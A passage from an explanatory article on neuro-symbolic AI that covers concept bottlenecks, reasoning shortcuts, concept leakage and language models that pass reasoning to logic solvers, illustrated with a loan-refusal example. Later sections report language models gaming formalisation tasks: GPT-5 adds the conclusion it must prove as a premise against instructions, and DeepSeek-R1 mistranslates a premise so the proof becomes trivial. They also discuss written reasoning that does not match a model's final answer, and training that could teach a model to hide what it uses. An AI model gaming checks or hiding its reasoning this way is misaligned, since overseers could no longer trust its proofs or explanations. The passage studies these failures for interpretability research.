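If the network gives the three concepts 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the score is 1.8 + 0.8 − 0.3 = 2.3, and the bank refuses her. She can see that hardship counts in an applicant's favour and that the model detected almost none in her case. If a loan officer reads her page and corrects "temporary hardship" to 1, the score becomes −0.4 and the model approves the loan.

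The correction works because the model is designed to base its decision on the concepts. With an attention heatmap, the officer would have had nothing equivalent to change. Marra and colleagues add that developers can train the model further on such corrections so that it does not repeat the mistake.

How much corrections reduce the overall error depends on the model's mistakes. Suppose the network misjudges hardship in 10 of every 100 applications, and 4 of those mistakes change the decision. Perfect corrections to that concept could prevent at most 4 wrong decisions, and an officer might have to read all 100 pages to find them. An accurate correction can even make a decision worse if the final step has adapted to the network's usual scores. If the network usually gives genuine hardship a 0.6, training will have fitted the formula to subtractions of about 1.8. When an officer enters 1, the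 formula subtracts 3, which may be too much.

The bottleneck can also reduce accuracy. If the concepts don't include seasonal income, the model has no proper way to use that information, even when the applicant explains it clearly. Marra and colleagues say that these models depend on a suitable vocabulary of concepts. A longer list loses less information, but people have to label more data and readers have more to check. An incomplete list can also lead the model to encode other information in the concept scores during training, a problem called concept leakage.

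Label-free versions reduce the work of labelling by using pretrained language and vision models to propose concepts and match them with a network's internal vectors. Marra and colleagues warn that the resulting concepts may inherit the pretrained models' misunderstandings. In the bank's case, if a language model associates "hospital" with insurance fraud, the new concept might carry that association under a neutral name. The officer would then see a readable label that no one had checked against examples.

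### Conditions for a readable trace

Marra and colleagues liken neural predicates to concept bottlenecks because both let a reader trace a prediction to the symbols that produced it. For this reason, they prefer explicit rules to training penalties. But the trace is readable only if their two conditions hold, that the reasoning is bounded and that the symbols have their intended meanings.

They do not specify how much reasoning is too much, but digit addition shows how quickly a trace can grow. A sum of two single digits has at most ten derivations, while a sum of 999 from two three-digit numbers has 1,000. A reader could start with the most probable derivation, which will often be enough. But if the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to its top reading of each of the six digits, the most probable reading of all six has a probability of only about 0.53. The remaining probability is spread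 over many other readings, and any single one of them explains little.

The condition about meaning is harder to check, because the trace doesn't show whether it holds. A network can reach correct answers with symbols that mean something unintended, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut. Even when the meanings are right, the trace starts from the symbols and doesn't show how the network produced them, so Marra and colleagues suggest studying the network separately, for instance by looking for circuits in it. To explain fully why the applicant's hardship score was 0.1, the bank would need both a trace of the decision and the kind of analysis that researchers apply to ordinary transformers.

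### The cost of exact reasoning

A system that derives its answers from rules also has more to compute. Thirty yes-or-no facts about an applicant can combine in more than a billion ways, and an exact probability has to account for all of them. Marra and colleagues note that this task, weighted model counting, is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case.

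Compiling the rules into an arithmetic circuit often reduces computation. For the rule "exactly one symbol is true", Xu and colleagues could reduce the number of steps from roughly the square of the number of symbols to a fixed multiple of that number. Once the circuit exists, the time for each answer is proportional to the circuit's size. But for some rules the circuit grows exponentially, and the system may run out of memory before it can answer anything.

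Marra and colleagues argue that people should not conclude from this that neuro-symbolic systems can't scale, and they list several ways to reduce the cost. These ways differ in what they leave for a reader to inspect:

- Some algorithms stop early and return guaranteed bounds. If the bank refuses applicants whose probability of meeting a rule is above 0.5, it is enough to know that the probability lies between 0.70 and 0.78. The derivations found by then are still valid, though the list may be incomplete.
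- Some systems use a cheap approximation in training and a full symbolic solver for predictions. Researchers have designed proteins this way, training on samples with several thousand interacting amino acids. The solver still applies the rules to each new case.
- A-NeSI trains a neural network to imitate the symbolic calculation, so that it can answer repeated questions quickly. If the bank used such a network for its decisions, it would get a probability without the derivations behind it, and would have replaced the readable part of the system with another network.

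With the last option, a system can have explicit rules and still make decisions that nobody can trace to them. An auditor therefore needs to know which program runs when an application arrives, not just whether the developer wrote rules.

### Symbols as checkpoints

Most of these systems expose their symbols at one point, between the network and the decision. *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (Yang, 2026) proposes that large language models should have several such points, called checkpoints. Yang requires that people can understand a checkpoint without a separate tool to interpret it, and that changing its value affects the rest of the computation.

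Yang's example is a model that handles refund requests. Before it acts, it produces readable intermediate results, including the amount of the refund. The company can inspect and change this amount, where a mistake would cost it most, before any money moves. A post-hoc explanation would come after the model had produced its output.

By this standard, a concept bottleneck is a single checkpoint. Yang argues that one is too few for a long computation, because a person who finds a bad result can't tell which earlier step caused it. Yang also rejects making every part of a model readable. Language models store more concepts than their vectors have entries by letting the concepts overlap, and Yang expects that giving each direction a single meaning would greatly reduce what a model can represent. The NLProlog system comes closer to the proposal. It builds a proof in readable steps and uses a network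 within each step to determine whether two pieces of text are similar enough to match.

Yang reports no experiments, and a general model would be hard to build. Existing systems of this kind mostly follow a fixed procedure for one task. A general model would need a vocabulary of symbols covering almost everything people ask about. Cyc, a project that began writing one by hand in the 1980s, never achieved this. Yang hopes to merge existing symbolic systems automatically. Developers would also have to decide which judgements to leave to the network, since some, such as whether two words are near-synonyms, are matters of degree that exact rules can't capture.

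The refund amount is also an unusually easy symbol to check, because an employee can compare it with the receipt. No such record exists for "temporary hardship". A loan officer at that checkpoint can easily change the value, but would have to read the applicant's page to know whether they should.

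## Correct answers from wrongly learned symbols

Because DeepProbLog learns to add handwritten digits from the sums alone, its network can assign the images any digits that produce the right sums. If those digits are wrong, the system has learned a reasoning shortcut.

The smallest example uses two images, each showing a 0 or a 1. A network reads the images, and a rule compares the two readings and answers "same" or "different". The training data contains only the correct answer for each pair. Suppose the network learns to read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0:

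| Images | Network's reading | Rule's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | same | same |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | different | different |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | different | different |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | same | same |

All four answers are right, although the network misreads every image. Training can't correct the mistake because it measures only the answers, and the table already covers every possible pair. Marra and colleagues describe an even more trivial solution. If the only requirement is that the digits in two images add up to the digit in a third, a network can satisfy this by reading every image as 0, since 0 + 0 = 0.

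### Counting the shortcuts

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, showed how to count the shortcuts in a task. Let g be the true concepts in an input, such as the two bits. A mapping α turns true concepts into the ones the network predicts, and β applies the rules to concepts to get a label. A mapping fits the training data if the predicted concepts always lead to the same label as the true ones. The number of mappings that fit is

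Σ 1[β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data], summed over every α the network can learn,

where the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. One of these mappings leaves every concept unchanged, and the others are shortcuts.

If the same network reads each of the two images separately, it can learn only four mappings. It can read the bits correctly, swap them, read everything as 0 or read everything as 1. The last two make every pair "same", so only the first two always give the right answer, and swapping the bits is a shortcut. A network that reads both images together can treat each of the four pairs differently, which allows 4⁴ = 256 mappings. Each pair has two possible readings that give the right answer, so 2⁴ = 16 mappings fit, and 15 of them are shortcuts.

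The count assumes that each input has definite concepts and that these concepts determine the label. It also leaves out networks that divide their probability between several readings. For probabilistic systems such as DeepProbLog, however, Marconato and colleagues proved that under the same two assumptions, any such network with a perfect score is a mixture of the mappings already counted. So if only the intended mapping fits, there are no shortcuts.

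The number of shortcuts depends on the rules, the combinations in the training data, the training objective and the network's design. If the rule adds the two bits instead of comparing them, a network that reads each image separately has no shortcut, because two 0s must add up to 0 and two 1s to 2.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025), an overview of the subject, illustrates the effect of data with a training set of only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network could get both right while reading 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. Thousands more pictures of these two sums would not help, but adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 removes every shortcut. The sum 5 + 5 fixes the reading of 5, which fixes 4 and 3, and 3 then fixes 2.

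The 2023 study tested how the network's design affected shortcut learning on two tasks whose training data included every combination. One task was to compute the XOR of three bits, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1, and the other was to add two digits. The researchers trained 30 nearly perfect models with each of three systems, DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks. Every model learned a shortcut on the XOR task, as did 83 to 100 per cent on the addition task, depending on the system. When the researchers made the networks process each bit or digit separately, no model learned a shortcut on either task. This remedy is harder to apply to a street scene, where a program must first work out which pixels belong to which object.

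Developers can also look for shortcuts before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules and offers a procedure that checks whether the intended mapping is the only one that satisfies those rules.

### Pedestrians encoded as red lights

In the main example from the 2023 study, a self-driving car must stop for a red light or a pedestrian, so a network that labels every pedestrian as a red light never makes the wrong decision. If engineers reused the network in an ambulance and added a rule that it may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance would drive on when there were pedestrians in the road.

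Marconato and colleagues measured the problem on BDD-OIA, a dataset of real driving scenes. DeepProbLog had to predict four actions, such as stopping or turning left, from 21 concepts that it learned without concept labels. If the network can learn any mapping and the data covers every combination, the number of mappings that fit has more than 900 digits.

They also trained all three systems to add handwritten digits using only 16 of the 100 possible pairs. The digits in each pair were both even or both odd. A network trained on these pairs can swap 0 with 5, 1 with 6, 2 with 7, 3 with 8 and 4 with 9 without getting any sum wrong. For example, it reads 4 + 8 as 9 + 3, which is still 12. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for the final answers and for the concepts behind them.

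| Task | System | Answers | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Even and odd sums | DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Even and odd sums | Semantic loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| Even and odd sums | Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |

The systems recognised almost no digits correctly, even when nearly all their sums were right. The driving result is harder to interpret because some of the concepts are difficult to recognise even for a network trained directly on concept labels, which scored only 60.3. Shortcuts probably explain much of the 21-point gap between that score and the driving result, but not all of the driving result's shortfall from 100.

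### Concept leakage

A symbol can also have roughly the right meaning and still leak extra information. Concept bottlenecks often pass on scores such as 0.9 instead of a plain yes or no, and the final step can use information in the exact score that the concept's name doesn't cover.

Suppose the bank's concepts include "temporary hardship" but not seasonal income. The network could learn to give hardship a score of 0.95 for seasonal workers and 0.65 for other people in difficulty. A reader would take both scores as a yes. But if the final step multiplies hardship by −3, as in the earlier example, it subtracts 2.85 for a seasonal worker and 1.95 for the others, which is enough to change some decisions. In the trace, the difference would appear to come from hardship, although it came from the type of work.

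Allowing only 0 or 1 would block this route but might make the decisions less accurate. According to *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026), concept bottlenecks remain prone to leakage when concept labels are scarce.

One result from the even and odd sums may be an example of leakage, although Marconato and colleagues did not test for it. In the semantic-loss system, a small neural network calculated the sum from the raw scores for both digits, instead of using a fixed addition rule as DeepProbLog does. The system's sums were almost always right, but the digits it rated most likely did not always add up to the correct sum. The small network was therefore not simply adding those digits. It may have used information in the scores of the less likely digits, which would be leakage. Or it may have learned a private code in which, say, 7 and 2 together mean 12. Giving the small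 network only the most likely digits could distinguish these explanations. If accuracy then fell sharply, the scores must have carried extra information.

### Removing shortcuts

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts. On the driving task, this raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4 to 60.5, while its action score fell from 71.4 to 68.2. Labels don't guarantee correct concepts unless they cover every combination of concepts, because a flexible network can learn the labelled combinations and keep a shortcut for the rest.

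A few labels can be enough in theory and still fail in practice. In the even and odd sums, fixing the readings of 4 and 9 leaves only the correct reading for all ten digits. But when the researchers labelled just those two digits, the concept score stayed at 0.1 for DeepProbLog and 0.2 for Logic Tensor Networks. This count of possible readings applies to networks that fit the training objective perfectly, and training can stop at a worse solution. The scores rose to 88.0 and 98.6 when the researchers also rewarded the networks for using all the digits about equally often. The semantic-loss system reached only 41.5 with the same labels and reward.

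*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* reduces the labelling to one example per concept. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues explain that such methods can remove as many shortcuts as full labelling if examples of each concept form a separate cluster inside the network. They also report that these methods have not prevented all shortcuts on the driving data.

Training on several tasks at once can teach a network the right symbols without any concept labels. The 2023 study used three pairs of digits: 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. A network trained only on their sums can read 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4, and still get every sum right. A network trained only on their products can read 2 as anything, because it only ever multiplies 2 by 0. No wrong reading fits both tasks. The concept scores were 0 for sums alone, between 38 and 78 for products alone, and above 98 for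 both together.

The tasks need to treat the confused concepts differently. For example, also asking which of two digits is larger still leaves some shortcuts in the addition task. For the self-driving car, emergency driving would be a good second task, because a red light and a pedestrian lead to different decisions in an emergency. Engineers would need training data for emergency driving before using the network in an ambulance.

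Another method makes the network reconstruct each image from the concepts it assigned to that image. If it reads both 4 and 8 as 6, the concept doesn't specify which digit to draw, so training discourages it from merging them. But a network that swaps 0 and 1 can still redraw both perfectly. When a network reads the two bits together, reconstruction reduces the number of mappings that fit from 16 to 4. If the network reads each image separately and has only swapped symbols, someone could use a few labelled images to rename its outputs after training.

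In the experiments, reconstruction did little by itself. On the even and odd sums, concept scores stayed at 0.1 or below, and Logic Tensor Networks' score on the sums fell from 98.1 to 76.3. Reconstructing a street scene would be much harder than redrawing a digit.

Shortcuts also depend on how the network is connected to the rules. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, linked each network output to exactly one logical statement. On variants of the digit tasks, this led to significantly fewer shortcuts than methods that pass on soft probabilities.

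### Uncertainty and the independence dispute

If developers can't remove a shortcut, they can try to make the system uncertain about the symbols the shortcut affects. A method called bears trains several networks, usually 5 to 10, and encourages them to solve the task with different readings of the concepts. One network might mistake pedestrians for red lights and another might mistake red lights for pedestrians, while both recognise green lights. Their averaged prediction is uncertain about pedestrians and red lights but confident about green lights. People can use this uncertainty to decide which concepts to label first. Agreement between the networks doesn't prove that a concept is right, since they may all have learned the same shortcut.

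A single network often can't express this uncertainty. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, studied systems that treat concepts as independent once the input is known. Suppose a network reads a 1 and a 0, and the correct answer is "different". The training data fits the readings (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally well, so a system that recognised its own uncertainty would give each a probability of 0.5. If the system treats the bits as independent, each bit has a probability of 0.5 of being 1, and all four readings get a probability of 0.25:

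| Reading | Answer | Ideal probability | Probability with independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | different | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0, 1 | different | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0, 0 | same | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1, 1 | same | 0 | 0.25 |

The system now gives the correct answer a probability of only 0.5. Training penalises this, which pushes the network to become confident in one reading, possibly the wrong one. Van Krieken and colleagues proved that, for most kinds of symbolic reasoning, assuming independence prevents systems from detecting their shortcuts.

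Other researchers had already defended independence against an earlier paper by van Krieken and others, *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024). The reply, *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), argues that the criticism relied on a non-standard semantic loss that left out negative examples. Its experiments suggest that independence helps networks learn by avoiding a winner-take-all effect that can occur when the training data allows several answers. Marra and colleagues add that independence is a modelling choice, so the 2025 result applies only to systems whose developers have imposed independence.

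These arguments are largely compatible. Independence may make training easier, but the calculation above follows from multiplying probabilities, however one defines the semantic loss. Developers who want to see the uncertainty can average several networks, as bears does, or use a model such as NeSyDM, which fills in the concepts in steps so that later ones can depend on earlier ones.

### Pretrained models

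Networks learn shortcuts because training rewards right answers regardless of which symbols produced them. In *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) propose skipping this training. Instead, a large pretrained model identifies the symbols in an image or text, and a program calculates the answer from them.

They compared this approach with systems whose networks learn from the program's answers, as in DeepProbLog. They looked at questions that a trained network got right and a pretrained model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, got wrong. The trained network's symbols were correct for none of these questions about stories of family relationships, 14 per cent of those about scenes of simple objects and 16 per cent of those about photographs of leaves. In one story, it invented the fact that Benjamin was Timothy's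 son. The problem was partly in the program's rules. The pretrained model had found the correct facts, but the rules were too limited to derive the answer from them, so a system needed a false fact to get the answer right.

The researchers selected cases in which the trained network had the advantage, so these figures are not overall error rates. The leaf figure is also uncertain because it depends on human raters who agreed only weakly about the leaves' edges and shapes and hardly at all about their texture.

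The best pretrained model was more accurate than the best trained system by 39 percentage points on family relationships and 15 on object scenes. It was 11 to 31 points less accurate on adding digits, evaluating handwritten arithmetic and identifying leaves. Larger models did better, and the ones in the study are now well behind the best available. Using a pretrained model removes the pressure to choose symbols that suit the program, but the model can still misread an image, so someone has to check its symbols too.

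### Misleading rule traces

When the car with the shortcut stops for a pedestrian, its rule trace lists a red light as the reason. The trace correctly shows that the system applied its red-light rule to a symbol named "red light", but it is misleading because there was no red light in the street. A formal proof that the car always stops for pedestrians would have the same weakness, since it would apply to the symbol "pedestrian" and not necessarily to people in the road.

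This doesn't make the car's decisions less accurate on the original task. Developers who need only correct decisions that obey the rules may be able to tolerate the shortcut, but a loan applicant contesting a refusal also needs the symbols to be right. In the lending model described earlier, the bank refuses people who have at least four bad accounts, or who have both a short credit history and at least one bad account. Suppose the bank uses only past decisions to train a network to read applications, and the network learns to report "at least four bad accounts" in both situations.

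An applicant with a short history and one bad account would then receive a trace showing at least four bad accounts. She could prove this wrong, and a loan officer could correct the symbol. But because the network never output a symbol for her short history, the system would then approve a loan that the bank's rules still require it to refuse. To find the shortcut, the bank would have to compare the network's symbols with the files of a sample of applicants, including some whose decisions were correct.

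## Language models that pass reasoning to solvers and programs

In most of the systems described so far, people choose the symbols and write the rules in advance. A language model can instead write both for each question, in logic or a programming language. It then passes them to a solver, a program that derives answers from formal statements by fixed rules, or to an interpreter, which runs code. The formulas and the derivation remain available, so a person can check how the answer follows.

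Researchers call the translation step autoformalisation. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), a survey, explains that this step matters because theorem provers and similar tools are reliable and explainable but only accept input in a precise logical format.

### From a sentence to a proof

Suppose the bank's policy says, "No applicant who was in hospital goes without a review." The loan applicant was in hospital, and she wants to know whether she will get a review. The language model translates the policy and the fact into first-order logic:

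∀x (Hospital(x) → Review(x))

Hospital(a)

Here a stands for the applicant, and the first formula means "for every x, if x was in hospital, x gets a review". The solver puts a in place of x, combines the result with the second formula, and derives Review(a).

Now suppose the model registers "No" but misses the second negative in "without":

| Step | Correct translation | Mistranslation |
|---|---|---|
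| Rule | ∀x (Hospital(x) → Review(x)) | ∀x (Hospital(x) → ¬Review(x)) |
| Fact | Hospital(a) | Hospital(a) |
| Rule applied to the applicant | Hospital(a) → Review(a) | Hospital(a) → ¬Review(a) |
| Conclusion | Review(a) | ¬Review(a) |

Both proofs are valid, but the second proves that she gets no review, the opposite of the bank's policy. The solver can't catch the mistake because it never receives the English sentence. Real models make this error. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (Akinfaderin and Diallo, 2026) describes a case in which a model misread the double negative in "There are no humans that are not made of glass" as meaning that no humans are made of glass.

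Their solver tests an argument by adding the negation of the conclusion to the premises and checking whether the result is contradictory. If it is, the conclusion follows. The solver also has to check that the premises don't contradict each other, because any conclusion follows from contradictory premises. If the model had written down both versions of the bank's rule, the solver could prove that the applicant gets a review and also that she doesn't. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025) checks for this problem by having the prover try to derive the statement "False".

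*Draft-and-Prune* (2026) separates translations that don't run from those that run but have the wrong meaning. A missing bracket is easy to notice because it stops the solver. Other errors are less obvious. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) points out that if a model writes "like" in one formula and "likes" in another, the solver treats them as unrelated and may fail to find a proof that should exist.

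### The first systems

Researchers built the first of these pipelines in 2022 and 2023. In PAL, a language model answered a word problem by writing a short Python program, and the interpreter did the arithmetic. If the applicant had missed three payments of €40 and owed a €5 fee on each, the program would compute 3 × (40 + 5) = 135. Faithful Chain-of-Thought used several formal languages. It is called faithful because the answer comes from running the translated steps, so those steps are known to have produced it.

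SatLM turned a problem into constraints and left a constraint solver to work out the steps. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues, 2026) describes two other systems, LINC and Logic-LM. LINC translated premises into first-order logic for a theorem prover. Logic-LM chose a type of solver to suit the problem and had the model revise its translation if the solver failed. Revision helps when a translation doesn't run, but the model has no reason to revise one that runs without errors and has the wrong meaning.

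### Accuracy with and without a solver

SemEval, a yearly series of competitions in language processing, included a task in 2026 on syllogisms, which are short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Language models tend to accept an argument if its conclusion is believable. In one training example, the premises are that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals. The conclusion, that every canine is a mammal, is true but doesn't follow from them. The organisers therefore measured a content effect as well as accuracy. The content effect is the average of the gaps in accuracy between plausible and implausible arguments and between valid and invalid ones, so lower is better.

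Kartáč and colleagues used a small model with 4 billion parameters to translate each sentence into logic, and a theorem prover called Prover9 to judge the argument. On their validation data, they compared this with three alternatives:

| Method | Accuracy | Content effect |
|---|---|---|
| Model translates, prover judges | 95.8% | 2.3 |
| Model translates straight into the prover's own notation, prover judges | 86.0% | 12.2 |
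| Model judges the original argument | 84.2% | 14.7 |
| Model translates, then judges its own formulas | 79.2% | 20.2 |

The model was evidently much better at translating the arguments than at working out what followed from them. The best method had the model write its formulas in LaTeX, a common format for mathematics, which a simple program then converted to Prover9's notation. When the model wrote Prover9's notation directly, 18 per cent of its formulas had syntax errors.

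On the official test of 191 syllogisms, the system answered 95.3 per cent correctly and ranked 19th of 35. The errors that were clearly its own came from mistranslation. In one, the model should have translated "not a computer" as ¬computer(x), but it invented the predicate noncomputer(x), which the prover could not relate to computer(x).

High accuracy on this test did not require a solver. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on arguments that used abstract placeholders instead of real things. It scored 96.3 per cent without a solver, which is two more correct answers out of 191. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, got a perfect combined score by extracting each argument's form and looking it up in a table of the 24 valid ones. That method is easy to inspect, but it works only because syllogisms have so few forms.

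A prover can also show which premises a conclusion depends on. Kartáč and colleagues removed one premise at a time and reran Prover9, counting a premise as relevant if the proof failed without it. This identified the relevant premises with an F1 score of 87.8, compared with 72.7 when the language model chose them. The method resembles removing words from a network's input, but it avoids unnatural inputs, because a set of formulas with one missing is still a normal input for a prover.

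Akinfaderin and Diallo had much less success with a solver. Their pipeline was right on 97.6 per cent of invalid syllogisms but only 52.2 per cent of valid ones, for an overall accuracy of 74.7 per cent. A mistranslation usually breaks the link between the premises and the conclusion, so the solver finds no proof and the system calls a valid argument invalid. If the bank's system fails to prove that the applicant is entitled to a review, the solver's verdict doesn't show whether she isn't entitled to one or the model mistranslated the policy.

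They therefore had five language-model classifiers vote on each argument and let the solver decide only when the vote was 3 to 2. Accuracy rose from 93.4 per cent for the vote alone to 94.3 per cent. The solver overturned the majority 30 times, 19 of them correctly. But this design limits interpretability, because the solver decided only 76 of the 960 cases and the other 884 answers came from a vote, with no proof behind them.

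### How often translations keep the meaning

Researchers call a translation faithful if it has the same meaning as the original. This differs from a faithful explanation, which describes what a model used to reach its output. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how often translations of 227 university-level mathematical statements into Lean were faithful. A computer can check proofs written in Lean and confirm that a statement is well formed, but it can't confirm that the statement has the meaning its author intended.

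An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote well-formed Lean for 87.2 per cent of the statements, but two AI judges accepted the translation as faithful for only 57.7 per cent of the statements. People reviewed all 67 rejected translations and confirmed that 54 had the wrong meaning, so at least 27 per cent of the translations that Lean had accepted were wrong.

Such errors can be hard to spot even when comparing the translation with the original. One original statement was that a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The translation looked right word for word, and one of three human reviewers gave it 10 out of 10. But some matrices have no inverse, and Lean's mathematical library sets their inverse to zero. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the translation without containing the identity, so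 the translated statement is false.

Checking each attempt with Lean led the agent to produce many more good translations, but also many more that were well formed and wrong. Without tools, GPT-5.2 wrote 54 well-formed statements, and the judges rejected 9 of them. When it could see Lean's error messages and try again, it wrote 203, and the judges rejected 76. The number of accepted statements rose from 45 to 127.

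Newer models make far fewer mistakes. In a single attempt, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote well-formed Lean for 94.3 and 96.0 per cent of the statements respectively, and GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83.3 per cent for each. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed the 54 rejected statements and found translation errors in only 4, so most of the rejections were the judge's mistakes. Claude was partly reviewing its own work, nobody reviewed the accepted translations, and the models may have seen the public textbooks in training. Even so, 83.3 per cent is far higher than the 20.7 per cent of GPT-5.2's single attempts that were accepted.

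Automatic judges become less useful for finding errors as errors become rarer. Suppose a judge rejects 10 per cent of good translations and misses 10 per cent of bad ones. If 30 of every 100 translations are bad, it rejects 27 bad ones and 7 good ones. If only 1 in 100 is bad, it rejects 11 good translations for each bad one it catches. A bank that paid an employee to check every rejected translation would then be paying mostly to check good ones.

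### Translations that make a proof too easy

A mistranslation can also let a model complete a proof that a faithful translation would not allow. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) looked for such mistranslations in GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, using 303 logic problems in English, and found no systematic sign of them when the models wrote the translation and the proof together. Even when told to prove a particular answer, the models often reported failure instead of forcing a proof.

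The results changed when the researchers split the work into two stages, translation and proof, and told the models not to alter the translation during the second. GPT-5 still added premises in the proof stage in 107 of 909 runs, most often the conclusion it was supposed to prove. DeepSeek-R1 almost never did this, but it sometimes mistranslated a premise in the first stage.

In one problem, a premise was that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion was that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. A proper proof needs a rule connecting Tokyo with the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were already about the last Olympics, so there was nothing left to prove, and it answered "true". GPT-5 translated the premise correctly but couldn't complete the proof, so it added the conclusion as a premise. It then answered "uncertain", apparently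 because the addition was illegitimate.

The correct answer was "true", so DeepSeek-R1 would score higher on accuracy even though it had misstated the premise. As with reasoning shortcuts, checking only the answer would miss this error. A program can catch GPT-5's addition by comparing the formulas from the two stages, but that comparison would miss DeepSeek-R1's error because its formulas never changed.

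*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) proposes a way to check a translation into logic without a correct one to compare it with. A model translates a sentence into logic, then back into English, then into logic again, and a solver tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. That test alone could miss the bank's mistake, because the wrong formula would become "No applicant who was in hospital gets a review", and an accurate translation of that sentence would give the same wrong formula. But a loan officer who can't read logic could compare the English version with the policy.

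### A misread green cylinder

Stein and colleagues propose using pretrained models to identify the symbols. They argue that training a specialised network for this task brings less benefit as pretrained models improve, and can teach the network the quirks of one dataset. When they added slight noise to images of handwritten arithmetic, accuracy fell by 21 percentage points for the specially trained system and 6 for the pretrained one. They also found that as questions about family relationships needed more steps, the pretrained model's accuracy stayed high when it used a program, but it did worse when it reasoned in words.

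In one case, the symbols showed where a mistake happened. The system had to name the material of a green cylinder in a picture, described as the same size as a yellow metal cube. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash identified the objects and their properties, and a program used these to find the answer. The system answered "rubber", but the cylinder was metal. The symbols showed that Gemini had labelled the cylinder as rubber, so the mistake was in reading the picture, not in the program's reasoning. Someone could correct that label and run the program again.

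Finding the error still requires looking at the picture, because a list that includes a rubber cylinder is internally consistent. The symbols also don't explain why Gemini classified the cylinder as rubber, although Stein and colleagues note that the material was hard to identify.

People wrote the programs in these experiments. Stein and colleagues regard choosing the symbols and the program for a new problem as the main remaining task, and they show ChatGPT writing faulty code for a question about a similar scene. When a model also writes the program, a reader has to check the code as well as the labels.

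### Written reasoning

Most current language models can write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, which is called chain of thought. The applicant could read this explanation without knowing any formal logic, and the bank would not need a solver. However, nothing forces the model's answer to follow from what it has written, whereas a solver uses only the formulas it receives. The model could write about income and still refuse the applicant because of the word "hospital".

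Yang cites research showing that written steps do not faithfully reflect a model's internal computation, and argues that correcting a step therefore does not reliably change the result. Kim and colleagues found a case in which DeepSeek-R1's final answer contradicted its written reasoning. In a problem about a design by someone named Max, the model translated "by Max" as "adored by Max". Its reasoning concluded that the answer was uncertain, but its final answer was "true". The correct answer was "false".

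Written reasoning can still show things that a proof leaves out. In the problem about the Olympics, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that its reading of the premise "would make the theorem trivial", and then used that reading. The finished proof contained no sign that the model had considered any other reading. The written reasoning is therefore worth keeping for anyone checking a translation, even though it may be incomplete.

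Training might also make a model's written reasoning less informative. Pruthi and colleagues trained models to use gender words while giving them almost no attention. Penalising a model for mentioning a word in its reasoning might likewise teach it to use the word without mentioning it. A solver's derivation is harder to distort like this because it can't leave out a premise that it uses. But the language model still supplies the premises. If the bank trained its model to refuse more applications, the model might learn to translate them in ways that make refusals easy to prove, and every derivation would still be valid.

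### Checking a result and explaining a decision

Marra and colleagues name AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving mathematical theorems, as a prominent example of combining neural and symbolic parts. A neural network proposes the steps of a proof, and the proof assistant Lean checks them. The proof may explain to a mathematician why the theorem is true, but passing Lean's check is no evidence of why the network proposed those steps, because the same proof would pass if it came from a mathematician or from a program that guessed at random.

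For software, knowing that a result holds is often enough. If a language model writes a proof that a program never reads memory it shouldn't, and a proof checker accepts it, an engineer can rely on the result without knowing why the model chose a particular line of the proof. The engineer still needs to read what the proof covers, because a program free of one kind of error can still be insecure. Marra and colleagues note more generally that a formal guarantee covers what people intended only if the specification captures it.

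Checking also works for proofs too long to read. Marra and colleagues note that some solvers can handle problems with millions of variables, which no person could work through. A derivation of that size can establish an answer but is useless as an explanation for a loan applicant.

For a loan decision, it matters whether the solver makes the decision or only confirms it. If the bank refuses exactly those applicants for whom the solver derives a refusal, the derivation is the reason for the decision, given the translated facts. This may not hold if a language model first picks applicants to refuse and the solver then searches for a rule that justifies each refusal. The model might pick an applicant because she mentioned the hospital, and the solver might correctly find that she has four bad accounts. The proof would be valid and its premises true, yet another applicant with four bad accounts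 might get a loan because the model never picked him.

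## Symbolic plans and rule-based policies for agents

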